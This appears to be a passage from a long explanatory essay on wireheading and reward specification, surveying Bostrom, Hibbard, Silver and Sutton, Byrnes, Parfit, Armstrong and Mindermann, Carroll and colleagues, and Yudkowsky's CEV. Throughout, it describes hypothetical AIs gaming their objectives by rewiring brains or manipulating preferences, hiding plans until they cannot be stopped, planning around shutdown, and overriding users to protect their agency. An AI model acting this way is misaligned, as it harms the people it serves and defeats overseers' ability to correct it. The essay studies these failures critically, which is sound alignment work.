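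Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use the same outcome as a warning. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce any moral theory it is given throughout the universe. It is named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly what it is told. Given hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each in an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. Given a theory that counts only suffering, it kills everyone painlessly, because that is the surest way to end human suffering.

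Muehlhauser and Helm also consider a machine whose only goal is human pleasure, defined as the "gloss" that the brain's hedonic hotspots add to a sensation. The machine might apply as much gloss as possible to everything people sense. It might instead restructure their brains so that one easily produced experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, gets all the gloss. These are the two tied options in the worked example. Muehlhauser and Helm do not claim to know which a machine would choose, and note that its exact behaviour would depend on how its designers specified the goal.

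In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants to give an AI a worthwhile final goal and picks happiness. The result may be what he calls perverse instantiation, in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. He starts with the goal "make us smile", which the AI achieves by paralysing people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. When the programmer forbids it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When the programmer tells it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

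Bostrom thinks even electrodes would be inefficient. A superintelligence might copy human minds into computers, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it forever on fast machines. If the copies counted as "us", this would produce far more pleasure than wires in living brains.

The idea of a wish that comes true in a terrible way is very old. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide written for an online reading group on the book, mentions genies and King Midas, and cites the 1947 story "With Folded Hands" as an early application of the idea to AI. The philosopher John Danaher sets out Bostrom's reasoning step by step for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He explains that careful programmers might still miss such outcomes because people's habits of thought stop them from considering solutions far outside what they expect. An AI may lack those habits,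 and paralysing people's faces into smiles would then be less work than thinking of jokes.

### Empty readings and real pleasure

Some of these examples produce a high reading without any pleasure, while others produce real bliss but displace everything else in people's lives. Even a strict hedonist would regard the paralysed faces and molecular smileys, which are in the first group, as worthless. Edgeworth's perfect hedonimeter would register no pleasure from them, but it would give its highest readings for electrodes that produced great and lasting pleasure.

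In some cases, it is unclear whether a machine has produced pleasure or only a high reading. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a machine whose definition of pleasure covers anything that works as a reward signal, in brains or in computers. It might build trillions of tiny digital minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number. If such minds feel nothing, like a chess program that assigns 1 to a win, the machine has produced high numbers but no pleasure. If they do feel something, it has produced an enormous amount of pleasure. The same uncertainty applies to Bostrom's recorded minute of ecstasy. A machine that pursued only the number would have no reason to find out whether it had produced any pleasure.

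### How the objective is defined

Each premise has its critics. Hibbard's dispute with Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, is relevant to the first. Hibbard had listed six conditions for a fair test of his proposal. The superintelligence would recognise human emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness by a method such as averaging, so that it gained nothing by changing the number of people. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another's happiness.

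Powell replied that the machine would find the brain's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Most of the conditions don't prevent this. If 100 people each have a happiness level of 100 for the rest of their lives, the average is 100 instead of 60, nobody has died early, the population is unchanged, and there is no unhappiness to weigh.

Hibbard answered that the goal was long-term life satisfaction, not drug-induced ecstasy. He said that people recognise this satisfaction in those who are physically and socially active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation, and that the machine would recognise it too. Powell objected that a machine could just as well switch on the "satisfaction centers".

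Hibbard's answer works if the objective covers how people actually live, because the first premise is then false. But his machine would rely on what it had learned to recognise as a satisfied life, and it might also classify people who merely looked active and loved as satisfied. To base the objective on how people actually live, designers would have to say what makes a life good, which they hoped to avoid by measuring happiness.

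### Rich lives and the ceiling of pleasure

The second premise is easy to defend for readings such as questionnaire scores, since anyone can circle a 10. For feelings, it depends on a forecast that a machine will work out how to keep a person in bliss for years, which nobody has yet done.

More serious doubts concern the third premise, because the best experiences may need rich lives. Bostrom himself suggests something like this in "Letter from Utopia", an imaginary letter from a being in a much better future. In a passage reprinted in Qualia Computing's *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, the letter's writer describes a mind built from a million years of lives, books, places and encounters. The writer claims that some ideas can form only from such wide experience, and that only those ideas give access to certain depths. If so, stimulating an ordinary brain with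 a wire could never reach those depths.

Suppose the richest lives rate 120 for how good they feel, and stimulation alone never rates above 100. With 100 people, the totals are 12,000 for rich lives and 10,000 for stimulation, so wireheading loses. But if the population can grow and resource needs are the same as before, the resources for 100 rich lives could instead support 1,000 stimulated minds. The totals are then 12,000 and 100,000, so wireheading still wins easily.

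A machine might also build the knowledge and memories directly, without the years that normally produce them. Each mind would then need more resources, but if it needed 12 units and had a felt utility of 100, 1,000 units would still support 83 minds, for a total of 8,300 against 6,000 for the original good lives. The objection therefore holds only if the pleasure depends on really having lived the life, or if making its ingredients takes nearly as many resources as living through them, and nobody knows whether either is true.

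Stimulation could raise total felt utility even if pleasure has a ceiling. There may be one, since brain cells can fire only so fast, and perhaps nothing feels better than the best moments people already have. But total felt utility is the sum over all the moments of a life, and ordinary lives reach the ceiling only briefly. Someone whose felt utility is 100 for one waking hour in sixteen and 50 for the rest averages about 53. Stimulation that kept it at 100 would nearly double that average without exceeding anything people feel naturally.

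A ceiling on each person's score would protect ordinary lives only if they could stay very close to it. Even then, the machine would compare the probabilities of reaching it. If good lives reach the ceiling nine times in ten and wireheading does so ninety-nine times in a hundred, wireheading has the higher expected score. Once everyone is at the ceiling, the total can rise only by adding people or time, which again favours minds that need few resources.

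### Whether a clever machine would know what people meant

Many people's first reaction is that no truly intelligent machine would be so stupid. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore observes that if a person proposed to make the world happy by forcibly rewiring everyone's brain, most people would see this as a sign of insanity. He asks what definition of intelligence lets a superintelligence propose the same thing.

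Bostrom replies that the AI may understand what its programmers meant, but its final goal is to make people happy, and it would care about the programmers' intentions only so far as they helped or hindered that goal. Similarly, a tax lawyer may know what a legislature intended and still use a loophole. The psychologist Steven Pinker dismisses fears that AI will try to take over, but he shares the assumption behind this reply, writing in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12* that "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

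A reader in the same discussion group made a sharper objection. If an AI told to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world cannot understand the restriction, the reader argued, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips" either. This is right about machines that act on the ordinary meaning of what people tell them. Their objective is no longer a function of a state or reading, so the argument that maximising measured welfare leads to wireheading fails at its first premise. But understanding protects people only if designers have connected it to the goal, and a machine whose goal is a happiness score has no such connection, however well it understands what people mean.

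The fourth premise also assumes that the objective does not penalise direct production. Designers could add a penalty for touching people's brains, but in Bostrom's sequence of goals about smiles, each prohibition leaves the next-best method open. These examples are invented, however, and do not prove that every list of prohibitions must fail.

A last difficulty is that a machine that will later wirehead people may behave well at first, because it cannot yet do otherwise or because it hides its plans until nobody can stop it. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety. Danaher accepts that this is possible but points out that such assumptions severely limit what anyone can claim to know. If a hypothesis predicts that a dangerous machine and a safe one will look the same in every test, no test can count against it. The argument better supports a claim about which option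 scores highest than a prediction of when a particular machine would choose it.

### Governments that target happiness scores

Institutions also pursue measured goals, and some economists want governments to pursue happiness. Richard Layard's 2005 book *Happiness* argued that maximising happiness should settle public choices that simple moral rules cannot, such as how to treat criminals. Frey and Stutzer's *Happiness and Public Choice* (2010) accepts that self-reported happiness scores are informative. People who report being happy smile more in company, seem happier to their friends and spouses, and are less likely to kill themselves. But researchers found these correlations when nobody gained anything by changing the scores.

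Frey and Stutzer argue that governments have a motive to manipulate a score once it matters politically. Governments have lowered official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Before the launch of the euro, countries had to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of national income and public debt below 60 per cent, and many of them, most notably Greece and Italy, met the limits with accounting tricks. Happiness figures are easier to manipulate, because many indicators exist and a government can adopt whichever one makes it look best. Citizens may also distort the figures, since someone who knows that low scores lead to government help has a reason to report being miserable.

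These distortions all change the measurement without changing how people feel, but Frey and Stutzer also describe two policies that would change people's feelings. A government might raise its national happiness indicator by inducing everyone to take a "happiness pill", or it might first lower people's material aspirations so that they appreciated later gains more. Frey and Stutzer argue that happiness maximisation cannot itself settle whether to allow such policies. Citizens would have to decide this at the constitutional level, when they choose the basic rules without knowing how those rules will affect them personally.

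Frey and Stutzer's evidence is indirect, since it comes from unemployment and deficits, and they report no government that has manipulated a happiness index. Governments also fit the fourth premise badly. Politicians pursue their own interests, voters can remove them, and no ministry can search every possible policy for the one with the highest score. Frey and Stutzer mostly treat these limits as reasons why maximisation would fail, but the limits also protect people from its worst results.

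Frey and Stutzer also object that maximisation reduces citizens to "metric stations", whose only role is to emit readings for someone else to act on. This objection would remain even if everyone reported their score honestly. People value having a say in decisions as well as the results, and lose some well-being when they have none. A maximiser could count that loss if it measured well-being accurately, but it could also cancel the loss with the pill. Frey and Stutzer had argued against maximising national happiness in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), and Stutzer still rejects the idea in *Happiness and Public Policy* (2019), partly because of the incentives to manipulate the indicators.

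### Rewards drawn from people and the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) make a proposal similar to Hibbard's. Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to increase a reward. They argue that AI has relied too heavily on human judgement. When an expert rates an AI's cake recipe, the rating reflects what the expert expects. Silver and Sutton would rather base the reward on what actually happens, for example by having someone eat the cake and report whether it was tasty.

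Silver and Sutton call such signals grounded rewards. They list many possible sources, including profit, exam results, carbon dioxide levels, "likes", and pleasure and pain. A single signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so they suggest a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user. If a user asks to become fitter, the AI's reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use this feedback to adjust the combination. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals below it.

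In a podcast interview, Silver applied the idea to an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. He said that if its overall goal were human well-being, and it understood people's signs of distress and happiness, it would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset anyone. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes the interview in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and applies the wireheading argument to it. An AI rewarded for its user's steps and heart rate could force the user to exercise endlessly under threat of death. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the AI could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. It could use drugs to increase the user's hours of sleep. If the reward includes signs of happiness and distress, the AI could score higher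 by forcing people to show more signs of happiness and fewer of distress, or by modifying them so that they do.

Byrnes thinks the two levels do not help. Suppose the network can choose among reward functions built from 100 different signals, a set of options he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If a powerful AI would behave dangerously under every one of these functions, a clever way of choosing among them gives no protection.

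Silver and Sutton could answer that user feedback exists to correct such mistakes. It would probably correct ordinary mistakes, since a user who hates the exercise plan can say so. But wireheading changes the user who gives the feedback. A user in permanent bliss reports complete satisfaction, so the top level registers success and corrects nothing. Silver's AI would stop making paperclips when people became distressed, but it could also remove the distress and keep making paperclips.

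Byrnes's scenarios are thought experiments about AI far more capable than the systems in his examples of present-day failures. He agrees that engineers can currently switch off a misbehaving system, change its reward and try again, but he expects this to fail once an AI can plan around being switched off. He also thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

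He is less worried about the kindness of today's language models, which largely inherit their behaviour from the human writing they learn from. But Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes the Era of Experience as its guide and trains its agents with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. Such agents could learn about human welfare only from their rewards and experience, so the choice of reward matters more for them than for a language model.

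## Satisfying people's preferences by changing them

One response to these problems is to build machines that give people what they want instead of maximising their pleasure. Most people do not want wires in their brains, so a machine that satisfied their preferences would seem to have no reason to put them there. It also would not count the deceived husband's contentment as success, because he wants his wife to be faithful.

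But it could make him stop caring whether she was faithful. A preference can be satisfied by changing the world or by changing the preference, and a score for satisfied preferences doesn't distinguish between the two. Curing an illness may take decades of research, while making patients indifferent to it might take one drug. The argument about maximising measured welfare therefore applies here too, except that the machine changes what people want instead of how they feel. It scores highest when people want things that are easy to provide.

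### Parfit's addictive drug

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines making someone addicted to a drug and giving them an ample supply for life. Every morning the addict wakes with an extremely strong desire for an injection. The desire itself is neither pleasant nor painful. It would become very painful if it went unmet for an hour, but the supply ensures that this never happens. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the addict spends the rest of each day as they did before the addiction.

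Whether the drug benefits the addict depends on how a theory of welfare combines desires. A summative theory adds up all fulfilled desires, weighted by strength. Suppose a person's ordinary desires have a total strength of 50 each day, of which 30 is fulfilled. A drug desire of strength 10, always fulfilled, raises the fulfilled total from 30 to 40. The share of desire that is fulfilled also rises, from 60 to 67 per cent, so a machine that maximises either measure should addict everybody.

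Defenders of summing could reply that most people also want not to be addicts. *global preferences* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, considers this reply but still finds that summative theories cannot make sense of the case. If the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 100 and is counted only once, eleven mornings of the drug outweigh it. Counting the wish every day would reverse the result, but a drug that caused a stronger craving would reverse it again. The post also considers torturing someone to fulfil their very strong desire for the torture to stop. That case is easier to explain away, because the victim already strongly wanted not to be tortured.

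Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction to a life with it, and on this view that preference determines which life is better for them, however many cravings the drug would satisfy. This solves the problem in the drug example, but a machine could change global preferences too. If it made someone prefer the life of an addict to every other life, a theory that counted only the new preference would again imply that the person was better off addicted.

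Another solution is to give no credit for creating preferences. Tomasik (2013), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes a machine that gives everyone the additional preference that 2 + 2 should equal 4. This makes the world better if what matters is that people have satisfied preferences, but achieves nothing if what matters is the content of the preferences they already have. Tomasik relates the second view to the philosopher Christoph Fehige's "anti-frustrationism", which holds that we should satisfy those who have preferences but have no duty to create satisfied preferrers. On this view, Parfit's drug brings no benefit. But a machine can also reduce frustration by removing a preference that is hard to satisfy, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether the old preference still matters once it is gone.

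### Preferences that adapt

People also lose preferences without a machine changing them. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to criticise the utilitarian view that society should satisfy whatever wants people happen to have. On this view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm if he no longer wants them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them.

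The philosopher Hugh Breakey defines adaptive preferences as those that people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or possible. Elster objects to how these preferences form. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that he describes an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and that his account does not depend on any objective idea of well-being. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more about what people lose, because those who have learned to expect little may stop wanting objectively good things, which can hold back reform in poor countries.

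According to the foreword to a later edition of Elster's book, if people's preferences could adapt without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so the aim of maximising satisfied preferences would give us no guidance. A machine with that aim could deny people almost everything and wait for them to adjust, or it could speed up the adjustment.

Not every adaptive preference is suspect. If a runner loses a leg and comes to love swimming, it would be odd to tell her that her new enthusiasm doesn't count. Breakey notes that few writers are willing to dismiss such preferences altogether. The foreword contrasts the fox with a Buddhist, suggesting that it matters whether people shape their own desires or have them shaped by a process they are unaware of. A machine that secretly changed people's desires would put them in the fox's position. If it openly persuaded them to want less, the case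 would be harder to classify.

### Present preferences against later ones

Suppose a woman wants to play the piano, and her wish has a strength of 5. A machine can help her, which satisfies the wish to 80 per cent. Or it can replace her wish with a wish of strength 10 to sit still, which it satisfies completely.

| Judged by | Helping her play | Replacing her wish |
|---|---|---|
| Her present preferences | 5 × 80% = 4 | 0 |
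| Her later preferences | 5 × 80% = 4 | 10 × 100% = 10 |

Helping her play the piano scores 4 by both her present and her later preferences, because it leaves her wish unchanged. Replacing that wish with a wish to sit still scores 0 by her present preferences, since she will never play and does not now care about sitting still. If the machine used her later preferences, capping the strength of every wish at 5 would not change its choice, because sitting still would score 5 and the piano 4.

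The simplest protection is to count present preferences only. The machine then gains nothing by changing what she wants, and it helps her play. But it also ignores every later change of mind, including the ones people make for good reasons, and it may serve people badly when their present preferences are foolish. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2012) describes a small child who insists on having a hot coal, a strong present preference that no parent should satisfy.

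Kaufman also points out that some of those affected by a decision have no preferences yet. He imagines visiting a society where pregnant women commonly drink a lot. They believe his account of the damage this does but answer that "the baby doesn't care". Early enough in pregnancy this is true, because the fetus cannot yet prefer anything, but it seems wrong to ignore the suffering of the child it will become. The same applies to people who will be born centuries from now. A machine that counts only present preferences protects these future people only to the extent that people alive today care about them. If its designers also count future people's preferences, the machine can raise its score by arranging for those people to want very little.

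Counting only later preferences has the opposite fault, because the machine then replaces the pianist's wish. This approach would also permit forced wireheading. Kaufman imagines a future in which most people choose to be wireheaded at 30 but a few refuse. He finds forcing them repellent and considers valuing preferences for that reason. In a footnote, he adds that this works only for current preferences. Someone who objects now might, after trying the stimulation, have an even stronger preference for it to continue.

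*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on an online forum, imagines offering a pill to someone who is already happy. The pill would make them abandon their career, their goals and the people they love, but it would give them more satisfaction over their lifetime, including more satisfied desires. The essay argues that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who prefers to honour their present attachments. It accepts that people can be wrong about what is best for them. But someone who refuses the pill may already know exactly what it does. Their later approval would come from the pill, not from any discovery about their old life, so it would not deserve more weight on the grounds that they had learned more. What people would want if they knew more is a separate question, which belongs to value extrapolation.

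A cautious designer might require both sets of preferences to agree. Suppose the pianist would satisfy 40 per cent of her wish without help, for a score of 2. Helping her scores 4 by both sets of preferences, so it passes. Replacing her wish fails because it scores 0 by her present preferences. But this rule also blocks good changes that people resist beforehand. An addict who wants only the next dose may reject a treatment they would later be grateful for, and a child who hates reading may reject the lessons that would teach them to love it.

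The strictest rule forbids the machine from influencing preferences at all. It rules out replacing the pianist's wish, but it may also rule out helping her, because people who get better at the piano often come to want different things from it. The rule also requires the machine to know what she would have come to want if the machine had never existed.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's model of overriding

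A system can influence people and then mistake the result for their preferences. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

Their paper is about working out what people want from what they do. It describes a person by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. The result is the person's policy π, a complete list of what they would do in every situation:

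p(R) = π

Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. A woman who practises the piano every day may love it and plan well, or hate it and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Observing her for longer would not show which explanation is right, and neither would choosing the simpler one, because reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a pair about as simple as the original. The machine therefore needs assumptions about human rationality or wants that it cannot learn from behaviour alone.

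In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the same tools to model a machine that overrides human preferences, by means ranging from propaganda to drugs and brain surgery. The model has four steps.

1. The machine makes one choice at the start. It can leave the person alone, or it can pick a new reward function R′ and make them behave as a perfect maximiser of R′.
2. An observer tries to explain the person's behaviour in both situations. The person's reward function may be R throughout, or it may be a "twisted" function that equals R if the machine leaves them alone and R′ if it intervenes. Their planner may be rational throughout, or it may be rational only until the machine intervenes and then produce the imposed behaviour whatever the person wants.
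3. Three of the four combinations fit the behaviour. A rational planner with the twisted function means that the person now truly wants what R′ rewards. An overridden planner with R means that they still want what they always did, but the machine forces them to act otherwise. An overridden planner with the twisted function means that the machine controls them but happens to make them do what they now want. A rational planner with R does not fit, because it predicts no change in behaviour.
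4. To measure the harm, the observer calculates regret. This is the best score the person could have achieved on R, minus the score that the imposed behaviour achieves on R. If regret is high, the machine has overridden the person's reward function.

The model also explains why a machine that tries to serve people might override them. Suppose it is almost sure that R is the correct reward function but gives the twisted function a small probability ε. For a person who is perfectly rational, its two options have these expected scores:

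leaving the person alone = V(R)

overriding = ε × V(R′) + (1 − ε) × W

V(R) and V(R′) are the best possible scores on each reward function, and W is what the imposed behaviour scores on R.

In the piano example, V(R) is 4, V(R′) is 10 and W is 0. Overriding scores higher only if ε is above 0.4, so a machine that gave the twisted function a low probability would leave the pianist alone. But the machine can choose R′. It might pick a wish so strong and so easily satisfied that V(R′) is 30. If the wish also hardly interferes with her playing, W might be 3.9. Even if ε is only 0.01, overriding then scores 0.3 + 3.86 = 4.16, which is more than 4.

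The machine does not need this trick when people are not perfectly rational. If the pianist keeps putting off her practice, she might score only 3. Even when the machine is certain about what she wants, it can gain by leaving her reward function as it is and forcing her to pursue it perfectly, which scores 4.

Regret is a useful measure of manipulation, but it has no neutral point, so a machine that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which would distinguish respecting the pianist's laziness from exploiting it. Regret can also be used to identify an override only when R, what the person wants, is already known, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a machine cannot learn R from behaviour alone.

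### Reward functions that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues set this difficulty aside in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They assume that the machine knows everything a person might come to want and how its actions would change those wants, then ask what it should maximise.

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The machine still adds up rewards over time,

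total = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the state at time t and a_t is the action, but someone now has to decide which θ judges each step. If one plan is best according to every θ the person could reach, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise the problem is what they call normatively ambiguous.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories and thereby turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates this at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he has changed. Suppose the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, and doing nothing scores zero. Three exposures in a row then score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system makes Bob a conspiracy theorist although he objected at the start. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

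Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment, each of which gives a different answer to the question of who judges.

| Definition | Preferences that judge the machine | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The machine changes people early to earn higher ratings later |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
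| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or make people miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each moment without the machine | It gives up on improving preferences and can still push people off their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the machine must not alter how they develop | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
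| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | The machine is less capable and may still manipulate people for quick gains |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must choose it, and pursuing it can lead people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. Bob's system can make him a conspiracy theorist in a single step, and he then approves of everything it did. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the usual way of training language models on people's feedback, because people judge each answer after the model has had a chance to influence them.

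Initial reward seems safer, since the machine gains nothing by changing people's preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he may repeat that he wants conspiracy theories.

Serving people's initial preferences can also change them in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, so his AI assistant motivates him. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and rates every further step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would keep encouraging him forever. Natural shifts reward fails in the same case because it serves the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant,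 and he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

The machine's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. If the pianist's machine counts real-time reward and plans one year ahead, it scores 0 for replacing her wish and 4 for helping her, so it helps her. If it plans two years ahead, it scores 10 (0 + 10) for replacing the wish and 8 (4 + 4) for helping, so it replaces the wish. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where a machine can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. They prove that a machine that maximises real-time reward will make the switch if the average reward afterwards is higher than the best average without it and the machine plans far enough ahead.

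Planning only one step ahead has its own dangers, because a system that does so keeps choosing clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. Changing how far ahead a system plans can therefore remove some kinds of influence while encouraging others.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A plan is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From these plans, the machine picks one that no other beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. This extends the rule that present and later preferences must agree to cover every preference the person could come to have. In Bob's case, his two selves disagree so completely that the machine can't act. The same would happen to a therapy chatbot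 if a patient in an unhealthy state of mind saw recovery as a loss.

Bob's case seems easy because most people think his natural preferences deserve more respect. That judgement comes from the story rather than the mathematics, since the same numbers could describe a pupil who hates books until a teacher shows him some, and then the influence would look like education. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct objective may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone, so somebody has to decide which influences are legitimate.

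These small examples with invented numbers prove that each definition can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The model also cannot directly represent preferences about how one's preferences should change, which many people would cite in objecting to the pianist's treatment. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends and children in acceptable ways without having solved the problem in theory.

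### Users who steer the system

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies whether users can protect themselves. It models a user as having a rational part, which decides whether to open an item, and an impulsive part, which decides how long to stay. The system is built to hold people's attention for as long as possible. For example, a listener may want calm music while working but spend more time on a favourite singer.

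The listener can steer the system by sometimes refusing the singer. If she listens to the singer for 20 minutes on average and to calm music for 10, she must accept the singer less than half the time to make calm music the better offer for the system. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical planning horizon in this model. Users who look further ahead than this can align the system with their interests, while the others in effect become aligned with the system's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to reject an item, can greatly shorten the horizon users need. However, the model assumes that what the user truly wants stays fixed during a session, so the result doesn't cover a system that also changes what the rational part of the user wants.

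*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations, whose values change as generations replace one another or circumstances shift. It points out that an assistant tailored to a user's current preferences does not allow for these changes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose treating alignment as controlling how AI systems influence the development of human preferences.

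### Good advice and the loss of agency

In all these cases, the machine does something that at least one version of the person would reject. *Position* (2024), a conference paper on AI safety, argues that truthful AI systems that do what people intend could still harm them. People's intentions can be influenced, so a system that serves those intentions may gradually weaken people's ability to form and pursue intentions of their own. The paper proposes preserving people's long-term agency as a separate goal, which designers may need to optimise explicitly.

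In a hypothetical case, a woman asks an AI which job to take, how to answer a friend and what to do at the weekend. The advice is honest and better than her own judgement, so she follows it. After ten years she has had little practice in making decisions and no longer trusts herself to make them. She wanted each piece of advice when she asked for it and is grateful for it afterwards. Her case would therefore satisfy a rule that present and later preferences must agree, and a regret measure based on how well her life matches what she wants would not show a problem either.

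Supporters of the argument add that people have no biological or psychological protection against this kind of loss. Simple simulations of agents that learn by trial and error can reproduce it, which is evidence that the loss is possible but does not show that it happens to people who use AI for advice. People already rely on doctors, maps and accountants without obvious harm, and handing over dull decisions may leave them more time for the ones they care about.

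Making agency a goal also requires deciding who measures it. One version of the argument holds that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly judge whether an interaction preserves agency, because people may not notice that they are losing it. Such a system might refuse to advise someone who had thought carefully and preferred to delegate, overriding her preferences to protect her ability to act on them.

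## Whether extrapolated values would endorse wireheading

A machine that extrapolates values acts on what people would want if they knew more or reflected longer. The aim is to serve people's preferences without fixing them as they are now or rewarding the machine for changing them. Such a machine could overrule a child who wants to hold a hot coal without having to accept every wish that someone plants in a person's head. But if well-informed people would choose wireheading, the machine would provide it and would be doing what its designers had asked.

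### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

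Here the extrapolation changes only one belief. It is much harder to say what code Fred would want a powerful AI to have, especially since Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. He could become any of several different people, and today's Fred might not recognise them. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. Even if he has never seen a paperclip, he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

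Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how much trust an extrapolation deserves. Spread is unpredictability in a person's volition, as when chance events will decide whether Fred wants a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, Fred might refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

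Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone alive. It is what humanity would wish for if people satisfied several conditions:

- They "knew more", as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
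- They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, when in fact he just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Without the hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition does not include the murder.
- They "had grown up farther together". The system should model how people influence one another, and not what each would become alone in a padded cell.

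The system then acts only where these extrapolated wishes agree. It weighs their strength and clarity as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people may outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. In Yudkowsky's later account, given in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the system should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would still want to avoid that, but leave pizza toppings alone, since people might never agree on them.

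### Why Yudkowsky did not choose happiness

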